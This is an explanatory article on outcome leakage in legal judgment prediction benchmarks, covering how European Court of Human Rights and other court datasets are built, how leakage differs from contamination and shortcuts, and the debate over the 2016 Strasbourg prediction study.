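# Outcome leakage from source texts in legal and normative benchmarks

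## How court judgments become test questions for models

Legal judgment prediction is a natural language processing task in which a model reads an account of a court case and predicts the outcome. Researchers score the answers against what the court decided to compare how well models handle law. Nearly all the questions in these tests come from published judgments, which a court issues only after it has decided. This can cause outcome leakage, in which information about the correct answer gets into a question because whoever wrote, chose or edited the text knew that answer. Tests of moral judgment that draw on stories and online disputes may have the same problem.

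A typical test item comes from *Case of Association Ekin v. France* (2001), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021) use it as a sample in *LexGLUE*, a collection of seven English-language legal datasets. In 1987 Association Ekin, a group based in Bayonne, published *Euskadi at War*, a collective work on the Basque cause. The French interior ministry banned the book the next year on the ground that it promoted separatism and defended violence. The input is the numbered paragraphs in which the judges recount these events. The expected output is two labels, "right to a fair trial" and "freedom of expression", the rights that France had violated. In the simpler yes-or-no version of the task, the expected output is "violation". Both the input and the answers come from the judgment, where the input starts at paragraph 12 and the answers are on the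 last two pages.

A careful reader could work out part of that answer from the facts alone. The association first appealed in June 1988, the final French decision came in July 1997, and the Court held that nine years was too long. The freedom of expression question requires more legal analysis, because the judges had to decide whether the ban met a pressing social need and whether French courts could review such bans properly.

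### The parts of a judgment

Strasbourg judgments follow a fixed order, so a program can easily split them into sections. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) describe this order in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*. The procedure section comes first and traces the case through the Court itself. The facts section then gives the "circumstances of the case", meaning the applicant's story and its passage through the national courts, followed by the relevant domestic law. Under the heading "the law", the Court summarises each side's arguments on each alleged violation and gives its own reasoning. The operative provisions state the ruling and any money due. The judgment ends with any separate opinions, in which individual judges dissent or give their own reasons.

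The Court writes everything in a judgment except the separate opinions, including the facts. The Ekin judgment only partly shows when the Court wrote them. The judges deliberated in private on 18 January 2000 and 26 June 2001, adopted the text on the second date and delivered it on 17 July 2001. The individual sections are undated, so an outsider cannot tell whether someone drafted paragraph 12 before or after the judges had decided the case. However, the judges knew the result when they approved the final wording.

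### One application, from lodging to judgment

Ekin went through a filtering commission that no longer exists, so a newer case better shows the current procedure. The KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, took their government to court over its climate policy. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court rejected their appeal in May 2020, and they applied to the European Court of Human Rights on 26 November, according to their press kit (KlimaSeniorinnen, 2024). The paper record then consisted of the Swiss decisions, the application form and the document copies that every applicant must attach.

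The next stage is admissibility. According to the European Court of Human Rights' leaflet for applicants, *Your application to the ECHR*, a single judge rejects clearly inadmissible applications, a committee of three judges takes repetitive cases, and a chamber of seven takes the rest. Most applications end at this stage. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues report in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* that in 2020 the Court dismissed 37,289 applications on admissibility grounds, while 1,901 went on to a chamber or the Grand Chamber, which grouped them into 762 cases. After a single judge rejects an application, the applicant can neither appeal nor ask for more information, and the Court eventually destroys the file.

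Before a chamber examines the merits, the Court sends the complaint to the government concerned in a document known as a communicated case. It summarises the facts as the applicant describes them and lists questions for the government. Medvedeva and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 per cent of applications reach this stage. The Court communicated the Swiss case on 25 March 2021 and, as Agence Europe's *Launch of proceedings in second climate case* (2021) reported, put the document on its website on 6 April. After communication, the government files observations and the applicant replies.

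In April 2022 the Court announced that its Grand Chamber of seventeen judges would hear the case. Its judgment of 9 April 2024 found violations of the right to respect for private and family life and of the right of access to a court, as International IDEA's *European court finds rights violations in landmark climate judgment* (2024) records. The Court therefore published two accounts of the same dispute, three years apart. Dataset builders normally use the second, which is the only one that includes the verdict.

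### From download to score

Building a dataset takes little human reading. Researchers download judgments from HUDOC, the Court's online database, and split each one with regular expressions, which are search patterns that recognise headings such as "THE FACTS". They keep the sections they want as input and leave out the ruling. A program copies the label from the database's record of the outcome or from the ruling itself. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that all the LexGLUE labels were produced this way. No lawyers re-annotated a sample, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

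Aletras and colleagues used this approach for three articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, which cover torture, fair trial, and private and family life. For each article, they kept the English judgments, took every case with the less common outcome, and randomly selected an equal number with the more common outcome. This left 584 cases in total.

Court rulings are often more complicated than a yes or a no, so benchmark builders have to decide how to label them and which to leave out. Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021), in *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, began with six kinds of outcome from Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. They dropped appeals that had partly succeeded and partly failed on the main request, as well as those that the court had disposed of on formal grounds, and counted partial wins and losses as full ones. This reduced about 141,600 decisions to 85,268, each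 labeled "approval" or "dismissal".

The builders then divide the collection. A model learns from the training set, in which each text comes with its answer, and researchers adjust it on a smaller development set. The reported score comes from the test set, whose answers the model does not get. Many builders split by date. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, used Strasbourg cases up to 2013 for training and development and cases from 2014 to 2018 for the test. The test cases are then later than the training cases, as in real forecasting, but their texts still come from judgments.

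The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but it can mislead when one outcome is common. Suppose 66 of the 100 cases in a test ended in a violation, about the proportion in the 2019 Strasbourg test set. A rule that always answers "violation" would score 66 per cent without using the text of any case. This score is the majority baseline, and an accuracy below it is not a good result.

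Macro-F1 deals with the imbalance by scoring each possible answer separately. Precision, for the answer "violation", is the share of the model's "violation" answers that were correct. Recall is the share of the actual violations that the model found. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two answers. The always-"violation" rule has a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 1 on violations, so an F1 of 0.80. On "no violation" its F1 is 0, since it never gives that answer, and its macro-F1 is therefore 0.40. (The published figure for this rule on the real test set is 39.7, on a scale of 100.)

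A model that recognises 44 of the 66 violations and 22 of the 34 other cases is also right 66 times out of 100, but its F1 scores are 0.72 and 0.56 and its macro-F1 is 0.64.

In the German-language part of the Swiss test set, always answering "dismissal" is correct 80.3 per cent of the time, more often than any model that Niklaus and colleagues trained. On macro-F1, their best model scored 68.5, compared with 44.5 for always answering "dismissal". Both measures assess only the answers, so a model gets the same credit for a correct answer whether it applied the law or picked up on a phrase that gives away the outcome.

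### The main datasets

The 2019 Strasbourg dataset raised the number of cases to about 11,500 and supplied the full text of the facts. LexGLUE contains about 11,000 of these cases, split by date into 9,000 for training and 1,000 each for development and testing, and covers ten articles of the Convention. It sets two tasks on the same facts. In Task A, the model must predict which articles the Court found violated, and in Task B, which articles the applicant alleged or the Court considered. Task B is close to sorting by topic, since a complaint about a prison cell will usually invoke the article on inhuman treatment whether or not it succeeds. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) therefore adds a variant in which the model receives the allegations along with the facts, as the judges do, and must predict which allegations the Court upheld.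 *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses LexGLUE's Task B in its experiments.

China's CAIL2018 dataset is far larger, with more than 2.6 million criminal cases published by the Supreme People's Court (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, *CAIL2018*, 2018). A model must infer the applicable law articles, the charge and the prison term from the description of the facts. *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018), which describes the competition that used the data, attributes this size to the standard format of Chinese judgments, which makes facts and results easy to extract. The organisers removed rare charges and cases with several defendants. For the final stage, they tested entrants on 35,922 documents that had appeared after the entrants finalised their models.

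Malik and colleagues introduced the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC) in 2021. It contains 34,816 Supreme Court judgments from 1947 to April 2020, and *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) still describes it as the standard benchmark for Indian legal language processing. An Indian appeal may contain several claims, and *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) explains that the label is "accept" if at least one of them succeeded. The input is a portion of the judgment and can include much more than the facts. To get closer to a real case, *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) used a classifier to pick out the factual sentences and gave models those sentences together with the statutes and precedents.

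Swiss-Judgment-Prediction contains 85,000 decisions from 2000 to 2020 in German, French and Italian, and gives models only the facts of each case. Niklaus and colleagues chose the facts, arguing that they are less biased than the "considerations", the Swiss name for the court's legal reasoning, and that they are the section most like a general description of the case, which may be more widely available. Several court clerks also told them that about 10 per cent of drafting time goes to the facts, 85 per cent to the considerations and 5 per cent to the outcome. A model that needed the considerations would probably score higher but be of little use, because most of the work is done once they are written.

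This is a good argument that the task is useful, at least outside penal law, where clerks estimate that the facts take 45 per cent of the work. But the facts are still not independent of the verdict. Niklaus and colleagues concede in a footnote that courts draft the facts together with the considerations and often word them to support the reasoning. Their best model for German did much better on penal cases than on public-law ones, with a macro-F1 of 82.6 against 53.7. They list the extra work that clerks put into the facts of penal cases as one possible reason.

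### Why builders use judgments

Judgments are public and numerous. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) names HUDOC and China Judgments Online as the open databases behind much of the field. Pre-decision material, such as application forms and briefs, is much harder to get, and Medvedeva and colleagues find that courts generally give little access to it. Rule 33 of the European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025) opens the parties' documents to the public, under arrangements the Registrar makes and with exceptions for reasons such as privacy and public order, but this is far from offering a database that a program can download.

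Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that they used judgments "simply because we did not have access" to applications and briefs. They argued that the method should also work on filings if the facts in a judgment are similar enough to what the parties had filed. A long dispute over the scores centred on whether they are similar enough.

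## What outcome leakage is and what it is not

A judgment's account of the facts always differs from what the parties filed, if only because it is written later and by someone else. A useful definition of leakage has to distinguish the differences that reveal the answer to a test from those that are harmless.

*Leakage in data mining* (2012) gives a general definition of leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), what is legitimate depends on the time of the prediction, the population and the intended use. It also lists the usual sources of leakage: inputs that contain the answer, a fixed proxy for it, or information from after the outcome. In a hospital database where every entry has a date, an analyst can delete the entries made after the time of prediction.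 Leakage is harder to remove from a facts section, because one sentence can combine what an applicant wrote in 2019 with what the judges concluded in 2024.

### Two definitions

Call the outcome Y, the text that the model reads T, and the pre-decision record R. In a Strasbourg case, R might be the application form and its attachments. On the informational definition, T leaks Y if it tells a reader more about Y than R does. In symbols:

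I(Y;T|R) > 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is the average amount by which T reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has R. It equals H(Y|R) − H(Y|R,T), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit before someone sees the result and zero afterward.

Under the causal definition, a source text T leaks if the outcome, or the writer's expectation of it, influenced T. Medvedeva and colleagues rely on this idea when they require forecasting systems to use text from before the decision, so that the outcome cannot have influenced it. One way to apply the definition is to ask whether T would have read differently if the court had decided the other way on the same evidence.

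The two definitions give different results for evidence that arrives late. Suppose a prisoner complains of a cramped cell and states in the application form that it has 2.5 square metres of space per person. Two years later the government files a floor plan that shows 5 square metres, and the Court finds no violation. The facts section of the judgment describes the floor plan. A reader can infer far more about the outcome from T than from R, so T leaks on the informational definition. But a conscientious drafter would have described the plan whichever way the judges ruled, so T does not leak on the causal definition.

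Suppose the drafter also left out the prisoner's remark that the toilet had no door, because the judges had already decided that it made no difference. That omission is hindsight, and the causal definition identifies it as such. The informational definition combines the effects of the floor plan and the omitted remark in a single number. Real judgments regularly contain both kinds of change. Medvedeva and colleagues point out that the facts in a final judgment, unlike those in a communicated case, follow an investigation and include the government's side. They also warn that someone who knows the outcome may drop facts that turned out not to matter.

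A researcher could enlarge R to include the floor plan, which would then no longer count as a leak. This would work for someone who had the whole file as it stood when the hearing closed, but hardly anyone does. Without the file, the researcher still has to answer the causal question of which parts of the judgment came from the evidence and which came from the verdict.

Another weakness of the informational definition is that it assumes a perfect reader. If an application arrived a month after the deadline, the dates in R settle the outcome, so H(Y|R) is zero and no text can add information, even one that includes the words "the application was therefore late". But a model that reads those words does not have to work out from the dates that the application was late, so a test can score zero on this measure and still be far too easy.

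The causal definition is also difficult to use, because nobody can rerun a case with the opposite verdict, and an influence on the text may be real without affecting any score. The working definition of outcome leakage therefore combines parts of both definitions. Leakage occurs when a text contains information about the answer because someone who knew or expected the answer wrote, chose or edited the text.

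### What one phrase is worth

Suppose claimants won 50 of 100 employment claims and lost the other 50. The phrase "failed to" appears in the written facts of 30 lost cases and 5 won ones. A program that checks only for this phrase, answering "loss" if it is there and "win" if it is not, gets 30 losses and 45 wins right. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Bayes' rule shows how much a reader should learn from seeing the phrase:

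P(loss | "failed to") = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86

When the phrase is present, the chance of a loss rises from 50 per cent to about 86 per cent. Its absence lowers the chance to about 31 per cent (20 of 65 cases). Averaged over all 100 cases, knowing whether the phrase is present removes about 0.21 bits of the reader's initial one bit of uncertainty.

This arithmetic does not show that the phrase is a leak, because the 75 per cent would be the same whether the phrase came from the evidence or from the tribunal's conclusions. "The claimant failed to attend two disciplinary meetings" might come straight from the employer's dismissal letter, which existed long before the claim. If every "failed to" were of this sort, the phrase would add nothing to R, and the rule would be a crude way of reading the evidence. "The claimant failed to establish that the dismissal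 was unfair" is the tribunal's own conclusion. If every occurrence were like that, and the record otherwise left the odds even, the whole 0.21 bits would be leakage.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple model trained on British employment tribunal decisions used "claimant failed to" as a strong signal of a loss. A law professor and a doctoral candidate also each judged whether 30 three-word phrases gave away the result. They agreed on 73 per cent, and their difficulties fit the point about context.

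### Contamination, look-ahead, shortcuts and artefacts

Outcome leakage is a fault in the input, whereas contamination occurs when a model has already seen the test items or their answers in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a clear case of contamination. The researchers gave publicly available language models exercises from HumanEval, a programming test, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved one exercise and then wrote out the next four in the test, none of which was in its input, complete with the official solutions and a spelling mistake ("examble") from the original. It reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval this way. When the researchers withdrew credit for every reproduced item, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last among the four models compared.

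A HumanEval exercise describes a function and leaves the solver to write it, so this is contamination without outcome leakage. The opposite case is just as easy to find. No existing model can have read a judgment that a court publishes tomorrow, but the judgment's facts section may still leak. The fresh documents in the final stage of the CAIL2018 competition were likewise a good defence against contamination and no defence at all against leakage. (The vocabulary does not help here: Watson and colleagues call post-hoc judgments "potentially contaminated texts", by which they mean that the texts may leak.)

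Look-ahead also comes from training. It occurs when a model's training data contain information about the world that nobody had on the date of the supposed forecast, even if the data do not include the test item or its answer. Suppose a researcher asks a current model to predict, as if it were 2021, how the Strasbourg court will decide an obscure climate complaint. The training data probably cover the KlimaSeniorinnen ruling of April 2024, so the prediction can draw on how the Court came to treat such claims, which no lawyer knew in 2021. This can happen even if the complaint is absent from the training data and its text contains no hindsight.

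Finance researchers have studied look-ahead more than lawyers have. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) examines models that forecast stock returns using only the returns available on each past date, but whose training data run past that date. The later training data did not reliably help. In one set-up they generally made the forecasts less accurate, since relationships from a later period can be a poor guide to an earlier one. Look-ahead therefore makes a backtest unreliable, but it does not always inflate the results.

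*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) discusses a case closer to contamination. A language model's training data probably included both the 2020 announcement of a government loan to Kodak and the next day's reports that Kodak's shares had surged, so the model could recall the result rather than forecast it. The announcement does not reveal the surge, but the headline that the paper analyses, "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients", already reports a jump. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI systems in financial markets, counts texts that contain hindsight as a form of look-ahead bias, so outcome leakage would fall under that term. For court cases, it is better to keep the two terms separate because the remedies differ. Using a model with an earlier training cutoff solves look-ahead bias but does not help when the judges approved the facts section after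 they had decided.

A shortcut is any cue that correlates with the right answer in a dataset but is unrelated to the ability being tested. Leaks often supply shortcuts, such as the phrase "failed to establish", but a shortcut can also exist without a leak. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling trained a model to classify Strasbourg judgments using only the judges' surnames, and it averaged 65 per cent accuracy. The Court assigns judges to a case before they decide it, so the verdict did not influence the list of names. But predicting verdicts from names does not test whether a model can reason about the right to a fair trial.

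Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the purpose of the test, as *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) stresses in its definition of spurious features. For example, an applicant who wants to know the odds of winning has good reason to consider the judges' names.

Question writers can also give away answers through their wording. In natural language inference, a standard test of reading, a model must say whether one sentence follows from another. Models have got many such items right after reading only one of the two sentences, because its wording hinted at the answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, describes this work and reports earlier research which found that models can answer multiple-choice law exams from the options alone. Removing the items that one model could answer this way did not stop the next model from answering others the same way.

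These artefacts are closely related to outcome leakage, because the examiner knows which option is correct and that knowledge influences the wording of all of them. But the clues come from different sources. When an exam question about a legal rule has no source text or court decision behind it, the clue comes from the examiner, who can remove it by rewriting the options. In the Strasbourg benchmarks, the possible answers are "violation" and "no violation" in every case, so the options reveal nothing. Any clue comes from the judgment, and rewriting the question does not remove it.

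### Identification, categorisation and forecasting

Whether a sentence is a leak also depends on the model's task. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) distinguishes three tasks that published papers have all called "prediction".

Outcome identification means finding the verdict in a text that states it. This clerical task is useful to lawyers planning a strategy, who want to know how past cases ended but don't have time to read them all. In *Litigation Analytics*, Vacek, Teo and colleagues built a system for this that extracts the result for each party from millions of American federal court dockets. Outcome-based categorisation means sorting decided cases by result, using text written after the decision that does not include the verdict. Researchers can use it to see which facts and arguments tend to go with which results.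 Outcome forecasting means predicting a decision using only material from before it was made.

Whether the sentence "The claim of unfair dismissal is not well founded" is a leak depends on the task. A system for outcome identification is supposed to find it. In categorisation it is a leak, and whoever prepared the text should have removed it. In forecasting it cannot be in the input, because the tribunal has not yet decided the case.

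The date of the forecast matters just as much. "The employment tribunal dismissed the claim" reveals the outcome to anyone forecasting the tribunal's decision. For someone forecasting the appeal, the same sentence is part of the record, and it would be odd to leave it out. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, make a similar point about users. Someone thinking of applying to Strasbourg has a personal account of events and the national courts' decisions, usually in the language of that country, but not the communicated case, which comes later. A law firm preparing for a hearing has its own written submissions. R, and therefore what counts as a leak, is different for each of them.

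*The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), a benchmark of British employment cases, acknowledges the debate over these labels but keeps the word "prediction" because it deliberately excludes explicit information about outcomes and leaves only facts and claims. That is a sensible precaution, and it makes the task categorisation rather than identification. The task is still not forecasting, because the facts come from a document that the tribunal wrote once it knew the result. Critics can also blur the line between identification and categorisation. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) complains that many studies "predict" a verdict from judgment text that includes the verdict. This describes identification, but it is too harsh on studies that use only the facts section.

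The disagreement depends on what "facts" means. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) treats the facts of a case as the one input known before the court begins its work. This is reasonable if "facts" means the events, which are over by then, but wrong if it means the paragraphs in the judgment. Medvedeva and McBride explain that the parties revise their accounts in response to each other, that witnesses may say something new at the hearing, and that lower courts usually have to settle disputes about what happened. The court then records the facts that bear on the legal rules it considers relevant, so nobody could have given those paragraphs to a model beforehand. By Medvedeva and McBride's count, about 7 per cent of the papers in the field used data that would allow real forecasting.

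### Some hard cases

Suppose a facts section contains the sentence "The tribunal did not accept the manager's account of the meeting." The record includes what the manager said but not whether the tribunal believed it, so the sentence is a leak under the informational definition. It is unclear whether it is a leak under the causal definition. The tribunal may have found against the employer because it disbelieved the manager, or it may have already sided with the claimant and then described the manager as unreliable, and the sentence would look the same in both cases.

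*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) divides a judge's work in a trial into establishing the facts from the evidence and then applying the law to them. Disbelieving the manager is part of establishing the facts. If a test is meant to cover the whole decision, that finding is part of the outcome, and a model that receives it has been given part of the answer, regardless of how the judges reasoned.

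But a test can also cover only the application of law, as many law school exams do. In one of the Chinese cases in Liu and colleagues' dataset, a restaurant and its landlord disputed when the restaurant had moved out. The restaurant submitted evidence that it had left on 31 May 2023, and the landlord submitted evidence that it was still there on 7 July. The judge found that the restaurant had not left before 7 July and therefore owed rent for June. If the task is to forecast the judgment, including that finding about the date would tell the model how the judge resolved the main dispute. If the task is to apply the law to established facts, the finding is fair input, and the right baseline is everything the judge found rather than everything the parties filed.

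Liu and colleagues measured how much the judge's version of the facts helps models classify claim outcomes. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, classified 50.7 per cent correctly when given the evidence lists and 55.8 per cent when given the facts in the judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 50.8 to 56.4 per cent. Part of the gain must come from having the fact-finding already done, which is legitimate if the test covers only the application of law. Hindsight in the judge's account may also contribute, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The researchers did not have the original filings, so they extracted the evidence lists from the published judgments. Those lists may therefore leak the outcome too, in which case the true gap would be larger.

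The choice of which findings to include may leak the outcome even when each finding is fair input. Suppose a cyclist sues the local council after hitting a pothole at night, and the judgment mentions that a street lamp had been out for a week. This detail is true and was in the council's maintenance log, on one page of a four-hundred-page file, but the judge included it only because it proved decisive. Suppose also that cyclists win 60 per cent of cases in which the nearest lamp was out, and that judges mention the lamp in 90 per cent of those wins but only 30 per cent of the losses. Someone who learns from the log that the lamp was out should put the cyclist's chances at 60 per cent, while someone who reads about it in the judgment should put them at about 82 per cent (0.54 / 0.66). The extra 22 points come from the judge's decision to mention the lamp.

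This counts as a leak on both definitions. The log is in R, but the judge's choice is not, and the outcome influenced that choice. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a formal condition for software that selects the most relevant parts of an input, and the condition applies equally well to judges. The selection is free of label leakage if knowing which parts were selected does not change the probabilities of the possible answers. A judge who writes up what mattered will nearly always fail this condition. The leak is also hard to remove, because the sentence about the lamp contains no suspicious word to mask. It need not be a shortcut, since a broken street lamp is a proper thing to reason about, and the model only avoids having to read the other 399 pages.

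The last difficult case is a facts section that a clerk drafts before the judges vote. The outcome cannot have influenced the draft, but an experienced clerk often has a good idea of how the case will go and may write accordingly. This is why the causal definition includes the writer's expectation. The informational definition can miss this case. If the clerk's expectation rests only on the file, the draft adds nothing that a perfect reader of the file could not have worked out, and I(Y;T|R) is zero. A real model is not a perfect reader, so it still benefits from the clerk's expert opinion. If the clerk has also heard how the presiding judge is leaning, the measure rises above zero. It can also rise for an innocent reason, when a persuasive draft changes the judges' minds and so helps produce the outcome.

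Material that the Strasbourg court itself issues before a decision can have the same problem. When it communicated the case of Arki against Hungary to the government in June 2014, it asked whether the applicants had suffered inhuman or degrading treatment "on account of their cramped prison conditions". Medvedeva and colleagues note that such questions often reflect how the Court characterises a complaint in law. A forecaster may use the question because it was public before the judgment, but a researcher testing whether a model can find the legal issue unaided should remove it.

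## The dispute over predicting the European Court of Human Rights

The dispute over whether a judgment's facts can substitute for the parties' filings began in 2016, when Aletras and colleagues reported, in a study of 584 cases, that a program could predict the European Court of Human Rights' decisions with an average accuracy of 79 per cent. Critics replied that the program had predicted nothing. A group at the University of Groningen tried to repeat the experiment and got lower scores. By 2023, the dispute had spread to 171 papers about courts around the world.

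### The 2016 experiment

The cases fell into three groups: 250 on Article 3 of the Convention (torture and inhuman treatment), 80 on Article 6 (fair trial) and 254 on Article 8 (private and family life). Half of each group had ended in a violation, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Aletras and colleagues trained separate models for each article.

The models were given frequencies of short word sequences rather than full sentences. After removing very common words, the researchers took the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words for each article and measured how often each one occurred in each section of each judgment. They also grouped sequences that tended to appear in the same cases into 30 clusters, which they called topics. One Article 3 topic, which they labelled "treatment by state officials", contains "police officer", "arrest", "ill treatment" and "beaten".

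The classifier was a linear support vector machine. It gives each feature a weight, positive if the feature is associated with violations and negative if it is associated with their absence, and predicts a violation when the weighted sum is above a cut-off. The researchers tested it by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the cases into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing once.

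Aletras and colleagues reported these accuracies, in per cent:

| Text given to the classifier | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 67 | 81 | 71 | 73 |
| Circumstances of the case | 68 | 82 | 77 | 76 |
| Relevant domestic law | 68 | 78 | 72 | 73 |
| The law (arguments and reasoning) | 56 | 68 | 62 | 62 |
| Full case without the ruling | 70 | 82 | 72 | 75 |
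| Topics | 78 | 81 | 76 | 78 |
| Topics and circumstances | 75 | 84 | 78 | 79 |

The circumstances section was the best single section, but only by a small margin. On Article 6 it beat the procedure section by one percentage point, which is less than one case out of 80. Nearly all of its lead comes from Article 8. The Article 6 figures are also very noisy, because each test part held only eight cases and a single answer moved that part's score by 12.5 points.

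Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the Court writes the circumstances section itself and decides which facts are relevant, so the wording may be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome". They gave three reasons for using the section anyway. First, the Court has limited powers to investigate and usually takes its facts from national courts, which have already heard and rejected the complaint. Second, the Court cannot openly admit to bias, so it has to frame its summaries neutrally and is unlikely to leave out a crucial event. Third, in a "cursory examination" of many judgments, they found that the parties seldom seemed to dispute the facts in this section and instead disputed whether those facts amounted to a violation.

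They conceded that subtler bias could remain despite all this, and they made their claim about real forecasting conditional on judgments resembling the parties' filings. They left this condition out of the abstract, where they wrote that the models "can predict the court's decisions with a strong accuracy".

### Pasquale and Cashwell's objections

Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, attack the study at length. Their central argument is that a prediction has to rest on material that exists before the event, but the Court releases the circumstances of the case together with the decision. They conclude that a program that reads those circumstances has found a correlation between two parts of one document. They compare this to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast from a nutritional report on the contents of the judge's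 plate.

The analogy is unfair to part of the study, because the circumstances do not normally contain the verdict in the way the plate contains the breakfast. A model that reads them still has to infer the verdict, which makes the task outcome-based categorisation rather than outcome identification. Releasing a text and a verdict together also does not prove that the verdict influenced the text, since a court could have drafted the text without regard to the verdict.

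So the argument needs a further premise about how judges draft opinions. Pasquale and Cashwell argue that almost any judge who writes an opinion to justify a result will know which version of the facts supports it. They expect such a judge to engage in "cherry-picking" (highlighting favourable facts) and "lemon-dropping" (omitting unfavourable ones).

They also answer the three reasons for trusting the text. On the Court's limited fact-finding, they complain that Aletras and colleagues do not say how much this reduces the problem. On neutrality, they reply that a court that cannot admit to bias has a motive to hide it, and a researcher would need to see it. On the parties' agreement, they reply that a forecaster is concerned with how the parties described the facts before the Court wrote its own version.

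When a national court rejected a complaint, it did not know whether the European Court of Human Rights would later find a violation. Its judgment may be slanted towards its own decision, but national courts rejected the complaints that later succeeded as well as those that failed, so the slant reveals little about the Court's verdict. Copying the national findings would therefore leak little, but the Court condenses them, and a drafter who knows the result can choose which findings to keep. Neutral wording does not prevent this. The parties' agreement does not prevent it either, because both sides can accept every sentence in a summary that leaves out something one of them thought important.

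Pasquale and Cashwell are less convincing when they suggest that the 79 per cent might be a coincidence. They argue that a researcher with enough data on judges' shirt buttons and breakfasts could find some pattern that raises accuracy from 50 to 79 per cent, much as margarine consumption happened to track Maine's divorce rate from 2000 to 2009. But cross-validation tests a pattern on cases that were not used to find it, and a coincidental pattern rarely predicts those well. Someone guessing at random on 584 balanced cases would score between 46 and 54 per cent about 95 times out of 100.

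Leakage is a much better explanation than coincidence because a pattern caused by leakage, unlike a coincidental one, will hold under cross-validation. The same court wrote the training and test judgments in the same way, so a drafting habit that reveals the outcome in one set will also reveal it in the other.

Much of their concern is about how the model might be used. Aletras had suggested to the press that such a system could pick out the applications most likely to involve violations. Pasquale and Cashwell point out that the topic most associated with Article 8 violations includes the words "son" and "russian", so a court that sorted its backlog this way might put sons ahead of daughters and Russians ahead of Poles. This is a good reason not to use the model for triage, but it doesn't show how much the verdict shaped the text. Pasquale and Cashwell ran no experiment of their own, so they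 could not say how many of the 79 points came from leakage.

### What the scores say about how judges decide

Aletras and colleagues also saw some support for legal realism in their results, because the circumstances predicted outcomes better than the law section did. Legal formalists hold that judges decide by applying legal rules to the facts, while realists hold that the rules are often indeterminate, that judges respond mainly to the facts themselves, and that in hard cases they respond primarily to non-legal reasons.

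Aletras and colleagues qualified their interpretation. They called the two sections crude stand-ins for non-legal facts and legal reasons, and allowed that a sophisticated formalist might read the results differently. They also noted that the cases that reach a Strasbourg judgment may be ones where the law was already unclear. Pasquale and Cashwell go further, arguing that the Court's admissibility rules had removed the disputes that the law settled outright. That is only partly true of this dataset, because Aletras and colleagues report that many of the no-violation cases had been held inadmissible and had no law section.

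The more basic problem with the inference, even with these hedges, is that facts can be the better predictor when judges are formalists. A court that heard only speeding cases and convicted everyone who drove faster than 50 kilometres an hour would be perfectly formalist. Its judgments would all quote the same rule, so every verdict could be predicted from the recorded speed but not from the legal part of the text. Facts vary from case to case much more than rules do, so a formalist would expect them to predict outcomes better. Pasquale and Cashwell make a similar point when they call it trivial that facts affect decisions, since a court that ignored them would be lawless.

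Leakage weakens the inference further. Suppose that the Strasbourg judges decided an application about slow proceedings entirely on precedent, and that a drafter then focused the account of the circumstances on the delays that the precedents made important. A classifier could do well on that text without any legal material as input, even though the law had determined both the decision and the choice of facts. We would expect the same high score if the judges had just felt sorry for the applicant, so the score does little to distinguish the two theories.

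Pasquale and Cashwell add that committed realists have particular reason to distrust this evidence. Some realists think judges are skilled at using doctrine to hide their real motives. Anyone who believes that has little reason to treat the judges' published account of the facts as a record of why they decided as they did.

The low score for the law section is due more to the method than to the judges. A person can often read the result there. In *Palau-Martinez v. France* (2003), for example, the Court begins paragraph 50 by recalling that it has found a violation of Articles 8 and 14. The classifier scored only 62 per cent on these sections, which some judgments lack, so it missed results that were openly stated. One likely reason is that the researchers removed a standard list of common words that includes "no" and "not", which makes "no violation" look the same as "violation".

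### The attempt to reproduce the result

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, the Groningen group, reported in 2020 that they could not reproduce the 79 per cent result. They did not have the application numbers that identify each case, so they could not tell which 584 cases the study had used. Chalkidis and colleagues, a team that included Aletras, had noted in 2019 that the 2016 release provided only features and no raw text. When the Groningen group applied the same methods to the cases they could obtain, including larger samples, they consistently got lower scores.

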